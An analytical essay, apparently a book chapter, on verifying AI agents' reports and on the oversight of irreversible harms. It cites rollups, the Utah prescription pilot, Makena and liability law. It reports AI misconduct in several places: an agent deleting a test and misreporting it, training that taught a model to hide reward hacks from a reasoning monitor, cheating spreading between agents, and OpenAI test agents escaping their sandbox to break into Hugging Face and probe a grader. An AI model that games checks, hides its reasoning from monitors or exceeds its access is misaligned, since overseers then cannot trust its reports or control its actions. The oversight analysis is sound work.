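Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is often more candid than the final report. The agent that deleted the test had noted the deletion in its reasoning but left it out of the summary, so someone who read the reasoning would have caught the false report.

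A training run at Google shows how developers can spoil this source of evidence. The training included a penalty for taking shortcuts, which was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

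That last figure is a share of hacks, not of all runs. If the signs of hacking track the real number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

There was more hacking than before, and four times as much of it was silent, but an overseer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

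The model could reduce the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcut in its reasoning while still taking it. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause of the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

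Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a theoretical reason to expect a similar pattern elsewhere. If a violation earns more reward on average than compliance, even after penalties from an imperfect monitor, training favours the violation, and more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. The same condition decides whether a fine deters a company. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive.

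Written reasoning is therefore most useful as evidence when nobody has trained the model to make it look good. At the start of Google's run, the model's reasoning mentioned almost nine in ten hacks, far better than the answers AISI got by asking. But outsiders usually have only the developer's word that it did not train the reasoning this way, so trusting the agent's attestation also requires trusting the developer's.

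### Results that stand unless someone objects

Blockchain engineers have built systems that accept claims about computer work first and can revoke them later. Ethereum is a public ledger on which thousands of computers repeat every calculation, which makes it secure but expensive. A "rollup" does the calculations elsewhere and posts only the results to Ethereum.

With an *optimistic* rollup, Ethereum accepts a posted result unless someone shows that it is wrong within a challenge window, typically about a week. The procedure is roughly as follows:

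1. An operator posts a result and puts down a deposit.
2. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the public data. A challenger who gets a different answer puts down a deposit too, which discourages frivolous challenges.
3. The two sides repeatedly halve the disputed calculation until they disagree about a single step. A million steps take about 20 halvings.
4. Ethereum carries out that one step itself and so learns who was wrong.
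5. The loser forfeits its deposit, and the challenger, if right, receives some of it. A liar could otherwise challenge itself under another name and get the whole deposit back.

Anyone withdrawing money from the rollup also has to wait until the window closes, so a liar who is caught before then never gets the money.

The challenge window protects nobody if no one can file a challenge. OP Mainnet, one of the largest optimistic rollups, had no working challenge procedure for more than two years, until June 2024. Users still waited a week for withdrawals, but in practice they were trusting the operator.

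The alternative, a *zero-knowledge* rollup, verifies first. The operator must attach a mathematical proof that the result follows from the rules, and Ethereum checks the proof before accepting the result, so nobody has to watch for fraud or wait a week. However, producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, and a mistake in the proof software could let a false result through.

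Proof suits an agent whose task has an exact definition. An agent that proves a theorem can submit the proof in a form that a computer checks, and the reader need not trust the agent at all. No such proof exists for "I chose a good hotel". A challenge window can cover more kinds of work, but only where evidence survives until a challenger looks:

| The agent's report | What a challenger could check later | Does a window work? |
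|---|---|---|
| "All the tests pass." | run the tests on a saved copy of the code | yes, and comparing the old and new test files would also expose a deleted test |
| "I bought the cheapest ticket." | prices at the time of purchase | only if someone other than the agent recorded them |
| "I deleted only files that nobody needed." | a backup | only if a backup exists |
| "I searched everywhere and found nothing." | a second search | partly, since a find disproves the report but another failure doesn't confirm it |

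Platforms can make it safer to accept an agent's report before verifying it by keeping records that the agent cannot edit and by delaying payments or deletions until the period for revoking acceptance ends. For a small purchase, that period might be an hour instead of a week.

### Why nobody checks an honest agent

Suppose that checking a report costs a challenger c, that catching a false one pays R, and that a share p of reports are false. A challenger who checks a report gains pR − c on average, so checking pays only if

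p > c/R

If checking a report costs $2 and catching a false one earns $100, challengers lose money on average when fewer than 2% of reports are false. Fraud therefore never settles at zero under this arrangement. When it becomes rare, challengers stop checking, which makes cheating safer and more common until checking is profitable again. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma.

Cheating by AI agents can increase without anyone deciding to cheat. If a developer trains the next model on work that users accepted, any cheating in work they accepted without reading counts as success.

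Gray Swan's rates give an idea of the rewards challengers would need. The table assumes that a check costs $2 and never misses, and that every cheat leads to a false report.

| Model | Cheating rate | Reports read per cheat found | Reward needed to cover the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 | $250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 24 | $49 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | about 13 | $25 |
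| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2 | $4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.6 | $3 |

The best-behaved model is the hardest to monitor. A buyer who switches from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra gets far fewer false reports, but the remaining ones will probably go uncorrected for longer.

Competition between challengers raises the threshold. If ten of them check the same report and only the fastest gets the reward, each can expect a tenth of it, so the threshold becomes ten times as high. A platform could avoid this by assigning each report to one challenger at random.

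A larger deposit would pay for larger rewards. At 5% interest, tying up a $250 deposit for a week costs an honest operator only 24 cents. Wrong decisions can cost more. If challengers contested every report and the judge wrongly upheld 2% of the challenges to honest ones, the operator would lose about $5 per report. A rollup has almost no such errors because Ethereum can recompute the disputed step exactly. People judging whether an agent did a task "properly" will make more mistakes, so large deposits suit only reports with a definite right answer.

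The deposit also has to come from the company that runs the agent, since the agent has no money of its own. Losing the deposit gives the company a reason to choose or train a better model, but doesn't directly affect the agent that cheated.

An oversight body can keep challengers checking by planting false reports. TrueBit, an early proposal for outsourcing calculations from Ethereum, included deliberate errors for this reason. In the example with a 2% threshold, if 0.8% of real reports are false, adding 13 planted ones to every thousand real reports raises the share of false reports to about 2.1%, just above the threshold. Rewards for finding the planted reports would cost at most $1.30 per real report. The planted reports would also reveal s from the earlier formula, the share of false reports that challengers catch, which is otherwise very hard to measure. But they have to resemble real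 cheating, or challengers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

Paying people to audit a random sample avoids the dilemma, because auditors earn the same whether or not they find anything. It requires a budget and someone to check that the auditors actually examine the sample.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is using a *staged grant*, a permission that starts out narrow and closely checked, then widens as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

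| Patients | What a doctor does | Regime | Highest plausible error rate if the record is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | approves each prescription first | verify-before-grant | about 3% after the 100th |
| 101 to 500 | reviews each decision afterwards | presume-then-revoke, with every case audited | about 0.6% after the 500th |
| after the 500th | checks a weekly sample | presume-then-revoke, with random audits | depends on the size of the sample |

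This order is sensible because the state checks most closely when it knows least about the system. It also has a doctor review every early case, whether or not anyone complains, so the verifier's dilemma doesn't arise. The narrow task also limits the harm, since most mistakes with an acne cream irritate the skin and stop mattering when the patient stops using it.

The weekly sample has to be large enough to show if the system gets worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the doctor reviews 20 random cases a week and the error rate rises to 5%. The sample has a 64% chance of including at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. With five cases a week, the chance within two weeks would be only 40%.

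### What a clean record proves

The percentages in the last column of the Utah table follow from a short calculation. If the true error rate is ε and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives ε ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule gives an upper limit of 3% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500. The earlier limit of 10% a year for the Nimrod aircraft came from the same rule, with n = 30. A single error in 500 cases raises the upper limit from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

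The rule counts only the errors the reviewer notices. If a doctor catches half the errors, the limit doubles to 1.2% after 500 cases. A doctor who sees only the information the AI system saw may well make the same mistake. The count should also restart when the developer substantially changes the model, which can happen every few weeks for general-purpose agents.

Reports from agents that work together are probably not independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether cheating spreads between agents that can see each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If 500 clean reports come from ten separate teams, and in each team either everyone cheats or nobody does, the reports amount to only ten independent observations.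 As many as 26% of teams could then plausibly be cheating. An oversight body should therefore sample from many separate teams instead of reading hundreds of reports from one.

Vaid also found that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A public record of successful challenges works well for rollups, but other agents might learn how to cheat from it. The people who run a challenge system should be able to read that record, but the agents should not.

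A clean record is weak evidence that an agent won't cause a rare disaster. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million, an overseer would need about three million independent tasks without one. After 500 clean tasks, the chance of disaster could still be as high as 0.6% per task. If the disaster would cost a billion dollars, the expected loss could be as high as $6 million per task. The true risk is surely far lower for an acne service, but the overseer can conclude this because the system can prescribe only a few creams, rather than because its first 500 patients were fine. For an agent with access to a power grid, the overseer would have to limit what the agent can do or find evidence about why it behaves as it does.

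The rule also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is checking. Baum points out that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow safety rules only during that training. If an agent recognises the supervised stage of a staged grant, its 500 clean cases show how it behaves under supervision, and n for unsupervised work is still zero. The acne system probably cannot make this distinction, but more capable agents sometimes recognise tests.

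Overseers can make it harder for an agent to tell which tasks will be checked by recording every task in the same way and drawing the sample for review only after the agent has finished. This works less well against an agent that has learned which kinds of shortcut reviewers tend to miss, because it can take those shortcuts on every task and still have a clean record.

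## Harms that revocation cannot undo

If an agent deletes the only copy of a colleague's file, its owner can revoke its credential a minute later, and the file is still gone. Revocation ends a permission and repairs nothing. A regime that accepts claims first therefore also relies on somebody being able to undo, or pay for, whatever happened in the meantime. That can fail for four reasons:

- nobody can take back what the oversight body allowed
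- the harm is over before anyone notices it
- the company responsible cannot pay
- the authority has strong evidence against the claim and still takes years to withdraw its acceptance

### Published weights

The Beijing developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026. At first it was available only through Moonshot's own apps and API, but Moonshot promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. Once the weights were out, anyone could download and test the model, so a false safety claim about it would have been easy to expose. Exposing the claim would have achieved little, however, because Moonshot can switch off its own service but not other people's copies.

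Moonshot took a precaution that still works after publication. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of tasks, a version of the new model trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released model solved 81%. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over Kimi K3 on this test.

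When a model's weights are published, removing knowledge from the model is still a better safeguard than teaching it to refuse. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away fairly cheaply, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding the material and paying for the training.

Moonshot can also argue that its release added little danger, because by Moonshot's own count another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. That is a fair defence of one release, but it would be a poor rule for the whole industry. If every developer measured itself against the most dangerous model already public, a single careless release would raise the limit for everyone else.

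The first section used an invented risk of a 1% chance of irreversible loss each month. At that rate, a false claim that stands for six months carries about a 6% chance of such a loss. If people keep using downloaded copies for three years, the chance is about 30%, however quickly someone exposes the claim.

### A break-in that was over before the alarm

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 finished the main part of the break-in before OpenAI knew about it. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

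| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and sees forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team starts responding to an outage that the agents caused |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access through the rebuilt system |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
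| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The attack lasted about two and a half days and was over by the time the alert came, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Even a flawless response to the alert would not have prevented any of the harm to Hugging Face. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that when OpenAI asked for revocation of the credentials its agents had used, it learned that they had already been revoked.

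Replacing a stolen password doesn't undo the copying of data. The agents got into five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The damage was modest, partly because of what the agents were trying to do. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer graded their hacking test, so that they could fool it. Agents trying to disable a hospital's computers could have done far more damage in the same two and a half days.

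OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from this attack. OpenAI also missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff had seen forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the break-in, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what it meant. A better monitor would not have helped much if its alerts had reached the same people in the same way.

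### Losses larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when a party cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Suppose a company has $50 million in assets and its AI system could cause a $1 billion loss. Precautions costing $5 million would cut the chance of that loss from 2% to 0.5%.

The precautions prevent $15 million of expected harm, three times their cost. But the company can lose only the $50 million it has, so the precautions reduce its expected payments by only $750,000. A company that considers only its own finances will skip them. The precautions would pay for themselves only if the company had at least about $333 million in assets. If the law excused companies that had taken proper care, $250 million would be enough, because the precautions would then fully protect the company from lawsuits.

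A bigger fine doesn't solve this. In the first section's billion-dollar example, a fine of about $320 million made up for the 20% chance of detection. A court could collect only $50 million from this company, so the expected penalty is at most $10 million, and the company still profits from any lie worth more than that. Shavell (2005) points out that poor companies also take on too many risky projects because other people bear part of the cost.

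Small AI companies fit this description well. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) looks at start-ups that sell automated legal help. Such a firm can serve thousands of people cheaply, so one systematic error can lead to claims for damages that far exceed its assets. Its contracts also often limit its liability, and customers who chose an AI service because they couldn't afford a lawyer are unlikely to sue.

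OpenAI is much richer, but California's suit against it over the July attack shows that the law, like a defendant's wealth, can limit a penalty. The state is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua.

The penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. The suit names two OpenAI entities, its non-profit foundation and its public benefit corporation. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, notes that OpenAI has publicly reported only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million users who had relied on misleading statements,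 it would be $5 billion.

Court orders may matter more than the money. A court can order a company to stop running unmonitored tests whether or not the company could pay for an accident, so orders are more useful against a developer with little money, although they only protect people from the next attack.

### Twelve years to withdraw Makena

In February 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. The FDA used accelerated approval, a provisional route that lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it then runs another trial to confirm the benefit. In the early trial of 463 women, 36% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who took a placebo.

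The second trial, of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019 and found no real difference in how many babies came early or how healthy they were. That October, an FDA advisory committee voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which was held in October 2022. The FDA finally withdrew its approval on 6 April 2023. The revocation lag was therefore about 12 years, with eight spent getting the evidence and four spent acting on it.

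The approval slowed the collection of evidence. Few American women wanted to risk a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug, so the company recruited mostly abroad. Those women were at lower risk, which let the manufacturer and some doctors argue that Makena might still help high-risk women in the United States. This was a reasonable hypothesis, but the drug stayed on sale during the dispute, so the manufacturer kept earning money from it and women kept having weekly injections that probably did nothing for their babies.

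In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a quicker procedure for withdrawal. An expiry date would go further. If Makena's approval had been set to lapse in, say, 2018 unless a second trial had succeeded, the manufacturer would have had a strong reason to finish the trial sooner. An oversight body that provisionally accepts an AI developer's safety claim could set such a date at the start, before anyone has customers to lose.

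### What waiting is worth

Doctors could at least stop prescribing Makena, but some decisions can't be reversed at all. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a further reason to be careful with such decisions. They considered whether to develop a natural area, for example by logging an old forest, before anyone knows how much people will later value it. If the loggers wait, they can still cut the trees next year, but if they cut them now, nobody can choose to keep the forest once its value becomes clear.

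The same reasoning applies to model weights. In an invented example, publishing the weights benefits users by $10 million in each of two periods. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case published copies will cause $150 million of harm in the second period. By the end of the first period, testers will know for certain whether the model is dangerous.

| Decision | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
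|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $10 million | $10 million − 10% × $150 million = −$5 million | $5 million |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 90% × $10 million = $9 million | $9 million |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares publishing now with never publishing, and it favors publishing now because the expected gain is $5 million. But waiting is worth $9 million, so publishing now would have to be worth more than that, not just more than zero, to be the better choice. All of the value of waiting, which economists call an option value, comes from the chance to learn before acting. Without new information, publishing in the second period would lose $5 million on average, so the developer would never publish and waiting would be worth nothing.

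If the developer could recall the weights, it should publish at once, collect $10 million in the first period and withdraw the model if the tests went badly. That would be worth $19 million. Hosting is almost as reversible, since a developer can shut down a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Even if hosting brings users only $6 million in the first period, because they can't modify the model or run it privately, hosting first and then publishing the model if it proves safe is worth $15 million.

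The example favors delay because it assumes perfect tests. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, waiting is worth $2 million, and the developer would do better to publish immediately. The tests have to catch about 71% for waiting to break even. An oversight body that makes a developer wait without paying for good tests may therefore impose the cost of delay for little benefit.

### When delay does the damage

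Refusal can also cause irreversible harm. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after years of people with AIDS dying while promising drugs went through trials. A patient who dies waiting for better evidence has lost as much as one who dies from a bad drug. Officials also have a reason to undercount these deaths, because nobody can say for certain which patients an earlier approval would have saved, while the victims of a bad approval can appear before a committee.

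Security tools raise the same problem. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its network before criminals get in, but if the model arrives six months late, the hospital may already have lost its records. The organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June were using it for that kind of defence.

Suppose that publishing brings benefit b₁ in the first period and b₂ in the second, that the chance of danger is q, and that the harm would be H. With perfect tests, publishing now is better than waiting if

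b₁ > q(H − b₂)

The left side is what people permanently lose by waiting. The right side is the net harm that waiting avoids. In the example, $10 million is less than 10% × $140 million, or $14 million, so waiting is better. If the model would also prevent $10 million of break-ins during the first period, b₁ doubles to $20 million, which is more than $14 million, so publishing now is better.

The size and probability of a harm therefore matter more than irreversibility alone. With the original b₁ of $10 million and a possible harm of $150 million, waiting is better once the chance of danger exceeds about 7%. If the harm is $1 billion, the threshold falls to about 1%. At $100 billion, which a long attack on a large country's power supply could plausibly cost, a one-in-a-thousand chance justifies waiting unless the delay costs more than $100 million.

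The harm a release could do has a natural limit for some systems but not for others. An official deciding whether to approve a medicine can estimate how many people will take it and how badly it could hurt them. Nobody can make that estimate with much confidence for the published weights of a strong general-purpose model, because other people will decide what to connect it to. That uncertainty favours waiting when better tests are on the way. If they aren't, an official who keeps citing the uncertainty as a reason to wait is in effect refusing the release, and should defend the refusal openly.

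### Harm before any release

All of this assumes that the oversight body decides before the danger begins. A check at public release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and might never have happened, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from its models while it trains and tests them. Some tests have a legitimate reason for this. To learn what a thief could do with a stolen model, a developer has to switch off the model's refusals. But the model is then at its most dangerous during testing, so the test area needs tighter controls than the finished product. OpenAI did the opposite, putting protections on its public products that it did not use in these tests.

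An oversight body could instead require a check before a developer first gives a highly capable model software tools and even an indirect connection to an outside network. OpenAI has adopted part of this. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, use tools in training or testing, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their written reasoning. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI can change it at any time, and outsiders have only the company's word that it complies.

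Researchers run many small experiments, and a regulator that had to approve each one in advance would mostly delay harmless work. It would be better for the regulator to approve the test facility once, inspect it without warning, and require a new approval when the developer changes how the facility connects to the outside.

### Partial remedies

A staged grant suits published weights because the developer can host the model before releasing the weights. Moonshot left 12 days between the launch of K3.1 Pro and its deadline for the weights, and planned 11 for K3 in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US testing body CAISI made some use of the K3 interval. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes K3 as still awaiting its open release. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3's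 safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking, although it was much weaker at this than the leading American models.

Moonshot still released K3 as an open model. Neither institute could have stopped a Chinese company from doing so, so nobody had the power to use the information gained from the delay. The attention may have encouraged Moonshot to cut the hacking material from its next model. But 12 days is a short time to test a model that people will keep for years, and METR's most thorough review of Anthropic's models took far longer to appear. A regulator with authority over the developer should make publication depend on a test result instead of a date.

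Compulsory insurance helps when companies can't pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the premium makes a company pay in advance for losses it would otherwise leave to its victims. The law has to require the insurance, because a company with little to lose has no reason to buy it. In the earlier example, full cover for the $1 billion loss would cost about $20 million without the precautions and $5 million with them, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. The company would then have reason to spend $5 million on the precautions, because they would cut its premium by $15 million.

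That only works if the insurer can see whether the company takes the precautions. If it can't, it must charge the same price either way, and insurance makes the company more careless, because the company no longer risks even its own $50 million. Shavell reaches this conclusion in general in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), and warns that such requirements can keep out parties with few assets whose work would be worthwhile. For AI, an insurer would need roughly the access of a serious auditor before it could charge careful developers less than careless ones.

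A deposit is simpler but less effective. A company that has $50 million can't deposit $1 billion. Depositing the money it has doesn't raise the most it can lose, but it does stop its owners from moving that money elsewhere before the victims sue.

A default in favour of stopping can make an authority act faster, which insurance and deposits do not. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The opposite rule applied to the drug Makena, which stayed on sale until the FDA had won the argument for withdrawing it. Pausing an internal experiment for an afternoon causes little disruption, so a rule like OpenAI's can tolerate many false alarms. Taking a medicine from patients or a widely used model from its customers is much more disruptive, so the default in those cases should probably be an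 expiry date with plenty of notice.

Limits on what an agent can reach are the most useful protection when harm happens faster than people can detect it, because they reduce the loss even if nobody notices it. They are also easy to get wrong. OpenAI had cut many of its test environments off from the internet but left them connected to an internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested this arrangement and thought it was secure, but the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody had known about. A safer design would copy the necessary software in beforehand and leave no connection, though this would make some tests slower and rule out others.

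Agents also need to be kept separate from each other. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same hacking test. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If that reduction applied evenly to them, about seven would still have joined in, and in July a single agent found the working credentials and shared them with the rest.
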